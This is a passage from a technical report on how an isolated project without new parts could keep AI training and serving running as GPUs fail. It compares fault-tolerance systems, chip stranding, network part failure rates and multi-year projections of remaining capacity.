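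Most tokens need an expert on the failed chip. Mixtral 8x7B, the model Zhang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and uses two of eight experts in each layer to process a token. If the model chooses all experts equally often and a chip holds one expert per layer, only about one token in 10,000 never needs that chip. When Zhang and colleagues killed one process in a system modelled on ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer, all 16 chips stopped producing tokens for about 64 seconds while the system restarted and repeated the lost work.

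Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least one of DeepSeek's 40 servers would be down 18% of the time, using the average server uptime of 99.5% that Cui and colleagues reported for Delta:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18%.

This figure is a hundred times the 0.18% in the table because it includes all the time a broken server takes to return. With two spares, at least 40 of the 42 servers would be up 99.9% of the time, apart from brief stops to bring in a spare.

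Each failure also matters less in a larger fleet. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 312 replicas of 320 chips each, so losing one hardly reduces its capacity. An isolated project with 1,000 chips would have only three replicas, and each failure would temporarily remove a third of its capacity.

### Protecting requests in progress

Researchers disagree about what matters most when a serving replica fails. Jayakody and colleagues see saving the key-value cache as the central problem, while Saereesitthipitak and colleagues argue that returning the failed replica to service matters more. The amount of work lost depends largely on the length of the request. Jayakody and colleagues cite a case where eight H100s take about 20 minutes to process a million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model. A crash near the end would waste nearly all of that time, but a replica can rebuild the cache for a short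 conversation in seconds.

The simplest protection is a second copy of the cache in the server's main memory, but long texts can need more than 300 gigabytes. GhostServe, the system that Jayakody and colleagues built, saves memory with a method from data storage. Suppose that eight chips each hold one part of the cache, written as bits a₁ to a₈. The system stores their parity,

p = a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a₈,

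where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If the third chip loses its part, combining p with the other seven parts in the same way gives a₃ again. A more elaborate code with two parity parts can restore any two missing ones. It takes up a quarter of the memory of a full copy.

In tests on eight H200s, GhostServe recovered the cache up to 2.1 times as fast as existing methods. For an input of a million tokens, it added about nine seconds to prefill, compared with 2.6 minutes for full copies. Jayakody and colleagues simulated the failures by wiping a chip's memory, and assume that the chip can restart and rejoin the others. Their method therefore protects long requests from temporary faults but doesn't let a replica keep running after a chip fails permanently.

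LUMEN, the system by Cao and colleagues, stores each request's cache in the main memory of another replica's server. It chooses a server based on that server's queue and the number of copies already stored there. After a failure, LUMEN sends most interrupted requests to the replicas that hold their caches. If one of those replicas becomes overloaded, LUMEN reassigns the requests with the least cached text, since their caches take the least work to rebuild.

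LUMEN's tests support the view that, for ordinary requests, restoring capacity matters more than saving the cache. An older method that kept cache copies on one fixed neighbour shortened the period of slow service from 83.3 seconds to only 82.8 on eight replicas, and by about 23% on four. LUMEN shortened it to 29.9 seconds on eight replicas and halved it on four. It spreads the cache copies more evenly and also puts the failed replica to work before its full model has loaded.

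During that time, the failed replica runs a much smaller model that predicts the next few tokens for the busiest healthy replica. The healthy replica's full model checks all the predictions in one pass and discards any that are wrong. This speeds up the healthy replica without changing the quality of its answers.

### Keeping weights and replicas ready

When a serving program crashes on a healthy chip, the weights are still physically in the chip's memory, but they normally have to be reloaded because that memory belonged to the crashed program. Dynamo avoids the reload by having a separate process on each chip own the memory. The serving program can only read the weights, and its replacement can connect to them immediately. In tests with vLLM, a widely used serving program, this change alone made recovery only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, because starting the rest of the software still took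 more than a minute.

Dynamo can also keep a second copy of the serving program on the same chips, fully started but idle. The two copies share the weights, and the idle one has no cache until it takes over. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues tested this with four models and two serving programs. The replica was back in service 4.6 to 6.2 seconds after a crash, 13 to 29 times as fast as with an ordinary restart. The idle copy uses 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per chip, which reduced the cache by 9% in the test with two busy replicas. In that test, waits rose only briefly after the crash and only one request failed.

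Recovery in seven seconds would have saved an estimated 2,339 of the 2,967 chip-hours lost on NVIDIA's cluster. The cluster's lost capacity would have fallen from 0.11% to about 0.02%, not counting the time needed to detect failures. That saving is small, so the main benefits of faster recovery are probably shorter waits and less need for spare replicas.

When a chip fails, the idle program fails too. Dynamo can prepare for this by saving a snapshot of the started program to disk, then restoring it on healthy chips while reloading the weights. Recovery took 22 to 55 seconds in the tests but requires a full set of compatible chips. A project that had run out of spare servers would have to take those chips from another replica.

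Tarragon, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a large mixture-of-experts replica running when one of its chips fails. Spare memory on the expert chips holds inactive copies of experts from other chips. A routing table lists where each expert is, so when an expert chip stops responding, the attention chips send its tokens to a copy. The expert chips also stop waiting for a failed attention chip once they have enough tokens from the others. Tarragon continuously sends the attention chips' caches to a separate server, where other attention chips can retrieve them.

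With Mixtral on 16 H200s, the replica paused for 0.3 seconds when an expert chip failed and 0.4 seconds when an attention chip failed, instead of about 64 seconds. Without failures, its throughput was within 2.8% of the ordinary system's. Nobody has shown that this works as well with 320 chips, though the principle doesn't depend on the number of chips. The copies must fit in memory, which gets harder as chips fail and the remaining chips hold more experts.

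KevlarFlow, by Qian and colleagues, keeps the rest of a damaged replica in use by sharing a server from a healthy one. It is designed for models whose layers are spread over several servers. If the server with the third quarter of the layers fails, its neighbours connect to the server that holds the same quarter in another replica. That server then works for both replicas until a replacement is ready.

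The researchers tested it with a model of 8 billion weights on groups of eight and 16 small servers, each with one chip. Service recovered in about 30 seconds, and copying the caches in the background increased average response times by 2% to 4%. They call this recovery time a 20-fold improvement, but they compare it with the cited 10 minutes, which they did not measure on their own servers. They also report that users waited up to 379 times less for the first token. In that test, the ordinary system had lost half its capacity and was receiving more requests than it could handle. Its queue kept growing, so the ratio probably depends heavily on how long the test lasted. The borrowed server can do two jobs at full speed only if it had spare capacity.

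### Serving on fewer chips

These systems differ in what happens when a chip never returns:

| System | What it preserves | If the failed chip is permanently lost |
|---|---|---|
| GhostServe | Cached requests | The method does not cover this case |
| LUMEN | Cached requests and some capacity | Requests continue elsewhere, but the replica needs a new chip |
| Dynamo | Weights and a ready program | The replica can restart from a snapshot on other chips |
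| KevlarFlow | Cached requests and healthy servers | The replica continues if another one can share the missing layers |
| Tarragon | Cached requests and experts | The replica continues if other chips hold copies of the lost experts |
| FailSafe | Cached requests and weights | The replica continues on its remaining chips if the model fits |

*FailSafe* describes a system for servers that have lost chips. Standard serving software usually divides a model among one, two, four or eight chips, so a server with seven working chips uses only four. The main obstacle to using all seven is the attention calculation, which consists of separate parts called heads. A model with eight heads for its keys and values can't divide them evenly among seven chips. If one chip takes two heads, the other six are idle for half of that calculation.

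FailSafe gives each of the seven chips one head of its own and a copy of the eighth. Each chip runs the eighth head for different requests, so the work is roughly even. FailSafe also changes which chips hold which heads from layer to layer, to balance the cache. When a chip fails, the others each load a different part of its weights and cached text from the server's main memory. In one test this took 0.12 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for recalculating the lost cache and reloading the weights in the ordinary way.

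The researchers simulated eight servers of eight H100s, with chips dropping out and returning according to records from Google's cloud. FailSafe produced 28% more tokens on average than the standard method with Llama 3.1 70B, and 71% more with Mixtral 8x22B, a larger mixture-of-experts model that doesn't fit on four chips. Its output was 95% (Llama) and 92% (Mixtral) of what it would have been if throughput were exactly proportional to the number of working chips. A server that loses one chip in eight can therefore keep most of the remaining seven-eighths of its capacity, instead of half its capacity or none.

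Memory limits how far a replica can shrink. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 gigabytes. The chips' remaining memory is available for the cache, apart from some working space:

| H100s in the replica | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 640 GB | 500 GB | 63 GB |
| 7 | 560 GB | 420 GB | 60 GB |
| 4 | 320 GB | 180 GB | 45 GB |
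| 3 | 240 GB | 100 GB | 33 GB |

The smallest replica that *FailSafe* lists for this model has three chips. It can still answer requests, but it has a fifth of the cache memory of an eight-chip replica, so it can serve far fewer users at once. Dividing a fleet into smaller replicas leaves less total memory for the cache even when nothing fails, because each replica needs its own copy of the weights. In return, each failure stops fewer chips, and the operator can use small groups of chips that still work.

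An operator can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model needs at least 11 H100s at 16 bits per weight, six at eight bits, and three at four bits. These counts don't include room for the cache. Three of the four models in the Dynamo tests already used a four-bit format, including the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights took up roughly a terabyte across eight B200s. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues did not measure how this format affected the quality of the answers. A project that expects to lose chips should test compressed copies of its models against the originals while it can still run both.

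A smaller model saves even more hardware, since the 70-billion-weight Llama needs only three chips at full precision. However, it would usually give worse answers on difficult tasks, and the project must have it before losing the ability to train models. The weights of several models fit easily on ordinary disks, so keeping a range of sizes makes sense.

The operator can also keep the best model at full precision and answer fewer requests. Unlike an unfinished training run, a serving fleet can be useful with very little hardware. In the Dynamo tests, one eight-chip replica of GLM-5.2 handled 0.35 long requests per second without a queue, or about 30,000 a day. If only that replica were left, then at the failure rate on NVIDIA's cluster, service would stop for a few minutes about every three days while the replica restarted.

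## Counting the working chips that a dead chip makes unusable

A working chip is useful only if it can exchange data quickly with the other chips that share its task. When one of those chips dies, too few may remain to run the task, leaving the working ones idle. A project that subtracts only its dead chips from its total will therefore overestimate what it can still run.

How many chips are stranded depends on how many must work together. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a paper on scheduling training jobs, describes eight chips per server as an industry-wide convention. It notes that free chips in different servers are not interchangeable when a task needs the fast links inside one server. Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfinitePOD*, give a formula for the loss. If a fast-linked unit of H chips has lost f of them and the job needs groups of g chips, the number of stranded chips is

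(H − f) mod g,

which is the remainder after filling as many groups as possible. A server that has lost one of its eight chips strands the other seven if the job needs groups of eight. If the job needs groups of 16, two separate 32-chip units with one dead chip each strand 30 chips between them, but a single 64-chip unit with two dead chips strands only 14.

### A fleet that loses 5% of its chips a year

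Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of failing permanently each year, a rate between the middle and high cases estimated earlier, and that chips fail independently. After t years, a chip still works with probability s = 0.95ᵗ, and all the chips in a unit of n still work with probability sⁿ. For racks that need only 64 of their 72 chips, the share still usable is the binomial probability that at least 64 chips work, the standard formula for a k-out-of-n system.

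| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that still work | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 8-chip servers with every chip working | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 72-chip racks with every chip working | 2.5% | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 72-chip racks with at least 64 chips working | 99% | 73% | 28% |

The last row falls steeply because a rack can lose only eight chips and still qualify. The average rack has lost 3.6 chips after one year, 7.0 after two and 10.3 after three. By then, a job that needs 64 chips in every rack can use only 25% of the original chips, although 86% of them work. At the middle rate of 2% a year, 62% of servers are intact after three years and 97% of racks still qualify.

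These figures assume that a dead chip leaves its neighbours usable, but some faults may force staff to switch off a whole four-chip tray. If every dead chip made its whole tray unusable, only 32% of racks would have 64 usable chips after one year, and 0.2% after three.

Correlated failures would also change the results. If the same number of chips died but always in whole servers of eight, 86% of servers would be intact after three years instead of 29%. If chips died in whole trays of four, 94% of racks would still have at least 64 working chips after one year instead of 99%, but 52% would after three years instead of 28%. The effect reverses because clustered failures make the number of working chips vary more between racks, which at first drops a few racks below 64 but later keeps some at 64 or more after the average has fallen below that.

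Faults in shared parts make even more working chips unusable. A dead power shelf or link switch can idle a rack in which all 72 chips work, and the table does not count such losses.

### Moving good chips between servers

The most effective remedy is to consolidate the surviving chips. If eight servers have each lost one chip, technicians can dismantle one server and use its seven good chips to complete the other seven, which puts 56 stranded chips back to work. After three years at a 5% annual chip failure rate, a fleet that started with 1,000 servers has 292 intact ones if nobody moves any chips, but it has enough good chips to fill 857. The 143 empty servers also provide spare power supplies, memory and network cards. In a fleet of 72-chip racks, the surviving chips could fill 96% of the racks to 64 chips each.

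These results assume that technicians can remove one chip at a time. If each board carries two soldered chips, technicians can only swap whole boards, and after three years 74% of the original chips are on boards with no dead chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) shows that Google has put four chips on a board in all five generations of its training TPUs. With four chips per board, only 54% of the original chips are on boards with no dead chips after three years.

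Moving working chips between servers requires no new chips, but staff need the right tools, supplies such as thermal paste, and a way to test each machine afterwards. Handling can also damage working chips, so it makes sense to wait until several servers are damaged and repair them together.

### Spare chips and smaller groups

A project can instead keep spare chips in every rack. A job that uses 64 of 72 chips has eight spares per rack, which software can switch in without a technician. However, a spare in one rack can't replace a dead chip in another, so some racks run out while others have unused spares. Laying out the job for 56 chips per rack would keep 98% of racks in use after three years, and 76% of the original chips instead of 25%, but 22% of the chips would do no training from the first day. Cui and colleagues estimate that large clusters need 5% to 20% extra capacity to handle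 GPU failures, and a project that can't replace dead chips would need more.

Smaller groups strand fewer working chips. If a job can use any eight linked chips in a 72-chip rack, the formula gives an average of 3.6 stranded chips per rack after three years, so 81% of the original chips remain in use. This arrangement suits serving replicas that use eight chips each.

Training can also use groups of eight, though this slows large runs. Shou and colleagues simulated training the 405-billion-weight Llama model with different group sizes. Groups of eight were almost as fast as the best size on 1,024 chips, but they reduced speed by 8% on 4,096 chips, 17% on 8,192 and 31% on 16,384. An isolated project with a few thousand chips could therefore avoid most stranding in its racks by accepting slightly slower training.

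### Splitting the work unevenly

*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which uses damaged racks as they are. It addresses the problem that each failure makes more chips unusable when groups are larger. With groups of 64, if 0.1% of chips are dead, only 94% of the fleet is available, because nearly every dead chip disables a different group.

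In the simplest case of tensor parallelism, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Each chip takes some columns of A and the matching rows of B, and the group adds up the partial results. The total doesn't depend on the number of parts, so a group with 30 working chips can split the matrices 30 ways while a healthy group splits them 32 ways.

Combining gradients across training replicas becomes difficult because the parts no longer match. In Arfeen and colleagues' method, the healthy group rearranges its gradients into 30 parts, exchanges them with the damaged group, and then spreads the result over its 32 chips again. This slowed training by less than 1% in a test on two eight-chip servers. The damaged replica also processes less text per step so that it finishes at the same time as the others.

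In a simulated run on about 32,000 chips in linked groups of 32, dropping every replica that contained a dead chip reduced throughput by up to 12%, while splitting the work unevenly limited the loss to 3%. To keep the batch at full size without pausing, the first approach needed 90 spare groups and the second needed 16. A damaged group slows the others in its replica, so the software puts damaged groups together in as few replicas as possible. This leaves some healthy chips in those replicas unused, and an isolated project could use them for inference.

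Arfeen and colleagues also propose racks that can give the surviving chips up to 30% more power, which reduced the loss to less than 1%. An isolated project could use this only if its racks could already handle the extra power and heat.

The simulation covered fleets with up to about 0.4% of their chips dead, and groups that had shrunk from 32 chips to no fewer than 28. After three years of losing 5% of chips a year, the average group of 32 would have about 27 left. Uneven splitting may still work with that much damage. *FailSafe* uses a version of it to serve models on servers with up to three dead chips, but nobody has tested it on a training fleet that damaged. By then, laying out the whole job for smaller groups would probably be simpler.

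### Optical switches that route around failed blocks

Google's solution, described in *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), was to make whole blocks of chips interchangeable. Each of its TPU v4 supercomputers, in production since 2020, has 64 blocks, called cubes, of 64 chips. Fixed links connect the chips within a cube, and optical fibres run from the cubes to 48 switches that steer light with tiny mirrors. If a server fails, software takes its cube out of use, turns the mirrors to connect a healthy cube and restarts the job. *TPU v4* (2023) compares the switch to a plugboard that skips failed units.

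With fixed wiring, a job on 1,024 servers needed each server to be available 99.9% of the time. Optical switching lowered the requirement to 99%. Ironwood, Google's 2025 generation, also uses optical switching, with 144 cubes. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Ironwood can run four jobs of 32 cubes each and still have 16 cubes in reserve.

At a 5% annual loss with no repairs, all 16 spare cubes would be damaged or in use after about 13 days. If the staff rebuilt cubes by swapping undamaged four-chip boards, the four jobs could continue for about seven months. If they could swap single chips, the jobs could continue for 2.3 years. Optical switches shorten interruptions, but technicians have to rebuild the damaged cubes to make their working chips usable again.

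Shou and colleagues propose putting a small optical switch inside each optical module, so that a ring of chips can skip one dead server instead of a whole cube. They simulated jobs that use chips in groups of 32, using 160 days of fault records from a cluster of about 3,000 chips. Their design wasted 0.44% of chips, compared with 9.67% for 72-chip racks and 10.30% for Google's cubes. They had built only a test board, which lacked the switching component. A project would need to buy such hardware before losing its suppliers.

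| Remedy | Parts | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving good chips | Parts from broken machines | Skilled technicians | Few changes |
| Spares in each rack | Chips held back from the start | Little extra work | Few changes |
| Smaller groups | None | Engineers who can lay out the job again | New settings |
| Uneven splitting | None, unless racks need more power | Engineers who understand the training code | Major changes |
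| Optical switching | Switches installed in advance and spare blocks | Technicians to repair blocks | Special control software |

### Why training depends more on the cluster network

A large training run needs fast links between servers, so moving chips into complete servers is not enough. The model's replicas have to combine their gradients at every step, and the gradients of a 405-billion-weight model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

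An eight-chip serving replica does its heavy communication inside one server, and only requests and answers have to leave it. The GLM-5.2 replica that handled 0.35 long requests per second would send and receive less than 50 kilobytes of text per second, assuming four bytes per token, which an ordinary office network could carry. The replica still needs the links inside its server or rack, and Shou and colleagues note that when a link switch fails, every chip connected to it loses bandwidth. A replica that spans 40 servers, however, depends on the cluster network much as a training run does.

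Newer networks make training less vulnerable. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It splits each 800-gigabit network card into eight ports, each connected to a separate network. If the link from one port to its switch fails, the card loses about 12% of its bandwidth and the job continues. Losing a link between switches reduces bandwidth by 0.4%. The operators leave unstable links between switches in service and give repairs of failed ones low priority. An isolated project with such a network could put off many repairs, though it might have to relax the operators' rule that a training run starts only when every port works.

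### How often optical parts and switches fail

Published failure rates for network parts vary widely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their first switch fail each month, as do 0.051% of those switches, or about 0.7% and 0.6% a year. Zu and colleagues report that 0.005% of cables and 0.04% of optical switches fail per day, or 1.8% and 15% a year. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 5.3% of interruptions to switches and cables, or about 0.6 interruptions per 100 chips per year.

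Two estimates are much higher. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first link failure within half an hour. The calculation assumes that a link lasts five years on average, which makes failures almost 30 times as frequent as at Alibaba. At Alibaba's rate, the same cluster would have a failure about every 13 hours. *UB-Mesh* (2025) estimates 574 optical cable failures a year in a conventional network for about 8,000 chips, or seven per 100 chips. The paper predicts only 1.55 such failures a year for the design it promotes, which has 93% fewer optical modules. That looks too low, because the remaining 7% would have about 40 failures a year at the original rate.

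All of these rates count failures rather than permanent losses. *SHIFT* (2025) notes that optical modules fail more often than copper cables, but some faulty links need no new parts. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) notes that dust on optical connectors can make a link unstable or stop it from connecting. Staff may be able to fix such a link by cleaning the connectors.

### If the optical parts ran out first

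Each dead chip frees the network card and optical modules that connected it. Staff who reuse these parts should not run short as long as chips die faster than their links. With a 5% chip loss, chips would die faster than links at Google's 1.8% cable failure rate, even if every cable failure were permanent, but not at the link failure rate of seven per 100 chips. At the low chip loss rate of 0.5% a year, even Alibaba's links would fail faster than the chips.

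To isolate the effect of the network, suppose that no chips die, the project has no spare optical parts, and each failure permanently disconnects one chip. A training run that needs 90% of the original chips could continue for nearly six years at Google's failure rate, but only about a year and a half at the *UB-Mesh* rate. A run that could continue on fewer chips would last longer, since 83% of chips would still be connected after ten years at Google's rate and 48% at the *UB-Mesh* rate. These figures assume that staff move working optical parts to where they are needed. If they didn't, only 64% of eight-chip servers would have all their links after three years at Google's rate, and 18% at the *UB-Mesh* rate.

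If every optical module failed, serving replicas that fit inside one server or rack could still receive requests over copper cables and run for as long as their chips and internal links lasted. Synchronous training would have to fit within a single server or rack. Larger runs would need decoupled learners, which can exchange updates over slower connections.

Google's optical switches might run out sooner than its cables. At a failure rate of 15% a year, about seven of the 48 switches in a TPU v4 supercomputer would fail in the first year, though Zu and colleagues do not report how many can be repaired. Losing one switch affects a link on every cube. Google's software can route traffic around the missing switch. This slowed nine test workloads by 0.5% to 8.6%, but Zu and colleagues tested it with only one switch missing. A serving replica smaller than one cube doesn't need the optical switches.

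## Projecting training and serving over years without new parts

An isolated project might start with 100,000 working chips and permanently lose 5% of them a year. If that rate holds steady and power and cooling stay reliable, then for about 18 years the project could still complete a very large training run within a year. It would take about 46 years to shrink to a tenth of its original chips, which could still serve models. More realistic assumptions can widen or narrow this gap between training and serving, and a long enough power failure would end both at once.

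### From the starting stock to useful capacity

If every chip has the same chance of failing permanently in any given month, whatever its age, the average number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt),

where N₀ is the starting stock and λ is the number of permanent losses per chip-year. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses the same rule for the world's computing power, with an extra term for investment in new hardware. An isolated project has no such investment, so only the decay remains. The model's rate of 30% a year includes obsolescence, so it is useful here only as an extreme.

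Allowing for stranded chips and for time lost to interruptions gives

useful capacity = N₀ · e^(−λt) · u · G.

Here u is the share of working chips that the project can use. G is goodput for training and, for serving, the share of time that replicas are up. Spare chips count towards N₀ if the project runs them from the start. If K is the least capacity at which an activity still counts as going on, the activity lasts

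T = ln(N₀ · u · G/K)/λ years.

The choice of K matters a great deal, and it is partly a judgement.

### Memory limits and time limits

Training a model with a trillion weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes four, and the optimiser's two running averages take four each. The total is 16 terabytes, which fills 200 chips of 80 gigabytes and leaves no room for the text being processed. Serving the same model at one byte per weight takes one terabyte, or 13 chips. Two eight-chip servers would leave some room for the key-value cache.

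At a 5% loss rate, 100,000 chips would take 124 years to fall to 200, but training would become impractically slow long before that. For example, a run might need 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. *GATE* gives an H100's speed as about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 40% of that is useful, the run takes 145 days on 100,000 chips, a year on about 40,000 and 198 years on 200.

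The last of these runs would never finish, because its chips would fail first. A stock of N chips that decays at rate λ can do only N/λ chip-years of work in its remaining life, and this run needs about 40,000. A project would therefore need at least 2,000 chips to complete it at a 5% annual loss rate, and at least 12,000 at 30%.

A more practical limit is one year per run, which sets K at 40,000 chips. That limit is a judgement, and each doubling of it adds 14 years to how long the project can keep training at a 5% annual loss rate. A stricter standard would require the project to keep up with the largest models elsewhere. For five chip designs, starting with NVIDIA's V100, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years. A project losing 5% of its chips a year would still have 82% of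 them by then, so it would fall behind because of its rivals' better hardware rather than its own chip failures.

Serving has no comparable time limit. A single replica answers each request about as quickly as it would in a large fleet, as long as there is no queue. The minimum number of chips depends on how much traffic the fleet is meant to handle. Two useful cases are a tenth of the original stock (10,000 chips, or 625 replicas) and a single replica (16 chips).

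### How long each activity lasts

The table gives the number of years until 100,000 chips shrink to each minimum, if all working chips are usable and interruptions cost nothing.

| Permanent losses per chip-year | Year-long training run (40,000 chips) | Serving on a tenth of the stock (10,000 chips) | Serving on one replica (16 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46 | 115 | 437 |
| 5% | 18 | 46 | 175 |
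| 9% | 10 | 26 | 97 |
| 30% | 3 | 8 | 29 |

The last training run would have to start about half a year before the time in the table, because the stock keeps shrinking during the run.

In every row, serving on a tenth of the stock lasts about 2.5 times as long as year-long training runs, and the last replica lasts about 9.5 times as long. The loss rate cancels out because it divides both lifetimes:

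T(serving)/T(training) = ln(N₀/K(serving))/ln(N₀/K(training)).

A higher rate makes the whole decline faster but does not change how many chips each activity needs.

The ratio of serving time to training time depends on the starting stock. With 50,000 chips, training barely has enough at the start, and serving on a tenth of the stock lasts 10 times as long. With a million chips, a tenth of the stock is 100,000, which is more than the training run needs, so training outlasts serving. If serving instead needs a fixed minimum of 10,000 chips, it outlasts training by 28 years at a 5% loss rate, whatever the starting stock.

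Interruptions and working chips that can't be used shorten training more than serving. If 95% of working chips are usable and a training run has Llama 3's interruption rate with 10-minute recoveries, it needs about 49,000 working chips instead of 40,000. At a 5% annual loss rate, training ends after 14 years. Serving that needs only a tenth of the original stock lasts 45 years, about 3.2 times as long.

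### Why the longest figures are not forecasts

If chips failed independently at a constant 5% a year, the stock would fall to 16 chips after 175 years, give or take about 10 years. That range is falsely precise, because nobody has run a fleet of AI chips for even a tenth as long.

Failure data for hard drives is much better than for GPUs, but still inadequate for long forecasts. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) covers 2 million drive-years from the storage company Backblaze, about 18 times as much as Titan provides for GPUs. Only 2% of those drive-years came from drives more than eight years old. Models that made similar forecasts for the first three years differed by up to 18 percentage points in the share of drives they predicted would survive fifteen years. Different assumptions about future trends in failure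 rates changed the predicted share by up to 27 points.

An error that large in the survival estimate could determine whether the isolated project can still train. At a constant loss rate of 5% a year, 47,000 of its 100,000 chips still work after fifteen years, enough for a year-long run. If survival were 27 percentage points lower, only 20,000 would be left and the run would take at least two years.

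Amer and Long also found that good and bad years affect many drives at once. For groups with plenty of data, forecast ranges that should have contained 95% of annual failure counts contained only 44% when the model omitted this variation and 92% when it was included. Hard drives have moving parts, so their failure rates do not apply to chips. Backblaze's fleet included 99 drive models, but an isolated project might have only one or two kinds of chip, so a single design flaw could affect most of its stock.

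### Failure rates that rise with age

Titan's failure rate changed over time. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report about one failure a week in the early years, or 0.3% of the GPUs a year. Failures peaked after about three and a half years of service, when Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. With one GPU in each server, that is 23% of the GPUs a year. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, found that failures in which a GPU disconnected were also most frequent at an age of around three and a half years. Memory failures peaked twice, once near that age.

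By then NVIDIA had stopped making the GPU, but Titan's operators still obtained 9,500 replacements by July 2017, some from existing stock and some possibly newly made. An isolated project could not have obtained them. It would also have had difficulty repairing the old boards because, according to Zimmer and colleagues, the faulty component was hard to fix. Even after the replacements, the remaining 9,188 old GPUs failed at about five a day, or 20% a year.

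If an isolated project had Titan's early failure rate for three and a half years and then permanently lost 20% of its chips each year, year-long training runs would end after about 8 years, and serving on a tenth of the stock would end after 15. Serving would last less than twice as long as training, instead of 2.5 times as long.

If failure rates rise over time, the ratio of serving lifetime to training lifetime generally shrinks, because the later losses, which only serving can tolerate, come faster than the earlier ones. If the rate grows in proportion to age, the ratio becomes the square root of its value under a constant rate, so 2.5 falls to 1.6 and 9.5 falls to 3.1. For example, if the rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, training ends after 13.5 years, and serving that can run on a tenth of the stock ends after 21.5 years.

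### Interruptions that multiply as upkeep declines

Poor upkeep, by contrast, widens the gap, because it can end year-long training while every chip still works. If interruptions become three times as frequent as in Llama 3's run and recovery still takes 10 minutes, an ordinary synchronous job on 100,000 chips does the work of 38,000 perfect ones, which is slightly below the minimum.

If each restart also takes an hour, the best size for the job falls to about 17,000 chips, which do only as much work as 6,300 fault-free chips. The run would take more than six years even if no chips were permanently lost. Under the same conditions, a 16-chip serving replica would lose about 0.1% of its time to hardware faults.

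Decoupled learners could prevent most of this damage. If the project divided its 100,000 chips into eight learners that never waited for one another, they would do the work of about 48,000 perfect chips, even with these frequent failures and slow restarts. At a 5% loss rate, year-long runs would remain possible for about nine years. This assumes that the method trains equally good models at a scale where nobody has publicly tested it.

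### Spares and chips kept switched off

Spares held at the start extend training and serving by the same number of years. A reserve of 10,000 chips replaces two years of losses in a fleet of 100,000 that loses 5% a year, so training lasts 20 years instead of 18 and serving lasts 48 instead of 46. The ratio of serving time to training time falls slightly, from 2.5 to 2.4. Running all 110,000 chips from the beginning would add 1.9 years, almost as much, and would provide more computing power while the extra chips lasted.

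Switching chips off can save far more, provided they do not deteriorate in storage. The project could train on 40,000 chips and keep 60,000 in reserve, which would last 30 years at 2,000 losses a year. If it only served models, it could run 10,000 chips and keep 90,000 in reserve, which would last 180 years at 500 losses a year. The ratio of serving lifetime to training lifetime rises from 2.5 to 6 because serving can leave more of the stock unused.

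The 180-year figure is no more credible as a forecast than the 175 years for the last replica. Stored electronics also age, and corrosion like the silver sulphide that Oak Ridge National Laboratory found on Titan's boards might continue in a storeroom if the air contains sulphur compounds. Still, a project that has given up on training could reasonably switch off most of its chips, because running more than it needs would wear them out unnecessarily.

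### Dividing the chips between training and serving

A project that trains and serves at the same time reaches its limit sooner. A year-long run on 40,000 chips and a serving fleet of 10,000 need 50,000 chips in total, so at a 5% loss rate the project can do both for only 14 years. After that, it could keep training until year 18 by suspending service during each run. This does no lasting harm to a finished model, because its weights remain on disk, but users might have to wait a year.

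The project could also give its most reliable chips to training. Zimmer and colleagues did something similar on Titan. A job on 4,000 of Titan's old GPUs would have averaged 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on the replacements and 18.5 hours on an even mixture. They changed the scheduler's list so that large jobs were more likely to get the newer GPUs, while small jobs and jobs that didn't use GPUs more often got servers with old ones. In simulations, this gave large jobs 33% more time on reliable GPUs. After Titan adopted the method, smaller jobs had most of the failures for several months in a row.

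An isolated project would not have newer chips, but it could use the history of its old ones to judge which are likely to fail. At the peak of Titan's failures, a model from NVIDIA predicted which GPUs would fail with more than 90% accuracy, using their age, location and exposure to heat. Using the riskier chips for serving would slightly narrow the gap between training and serving.

Serving might also need more chips once the project can no longer train better models. According to *GATE*, letting a model reason for longer or try several solutions, using 10 to 100 times as much computing per answer, can substitute for roughly 10 times as much training. Most individual techniques stop working beyond that range. If every answer took 10 times as much computing, traffic that had needed 10,000 chips would need 100,000. The project would have to reserve the extra computing for its hardest questions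 or answer far fewer questions overall.

### Failures of power and cooling

The most dangerous failures of power and cooling are those that the project's staff cannot repair, because they end training and serving together. If these come at a constant rate of c a year, an activity that the chips alone could support for T years lasts on average

(1 − e^(−cT))/c years.

The table applies this to 100,000 chips with a 5% loss rate.

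| Average time until power or cooling fails for good | Year-long training runs | Serving on a tenth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 years | 46 years |
| 20 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 10 years | 8.4 years | 9.9 years |
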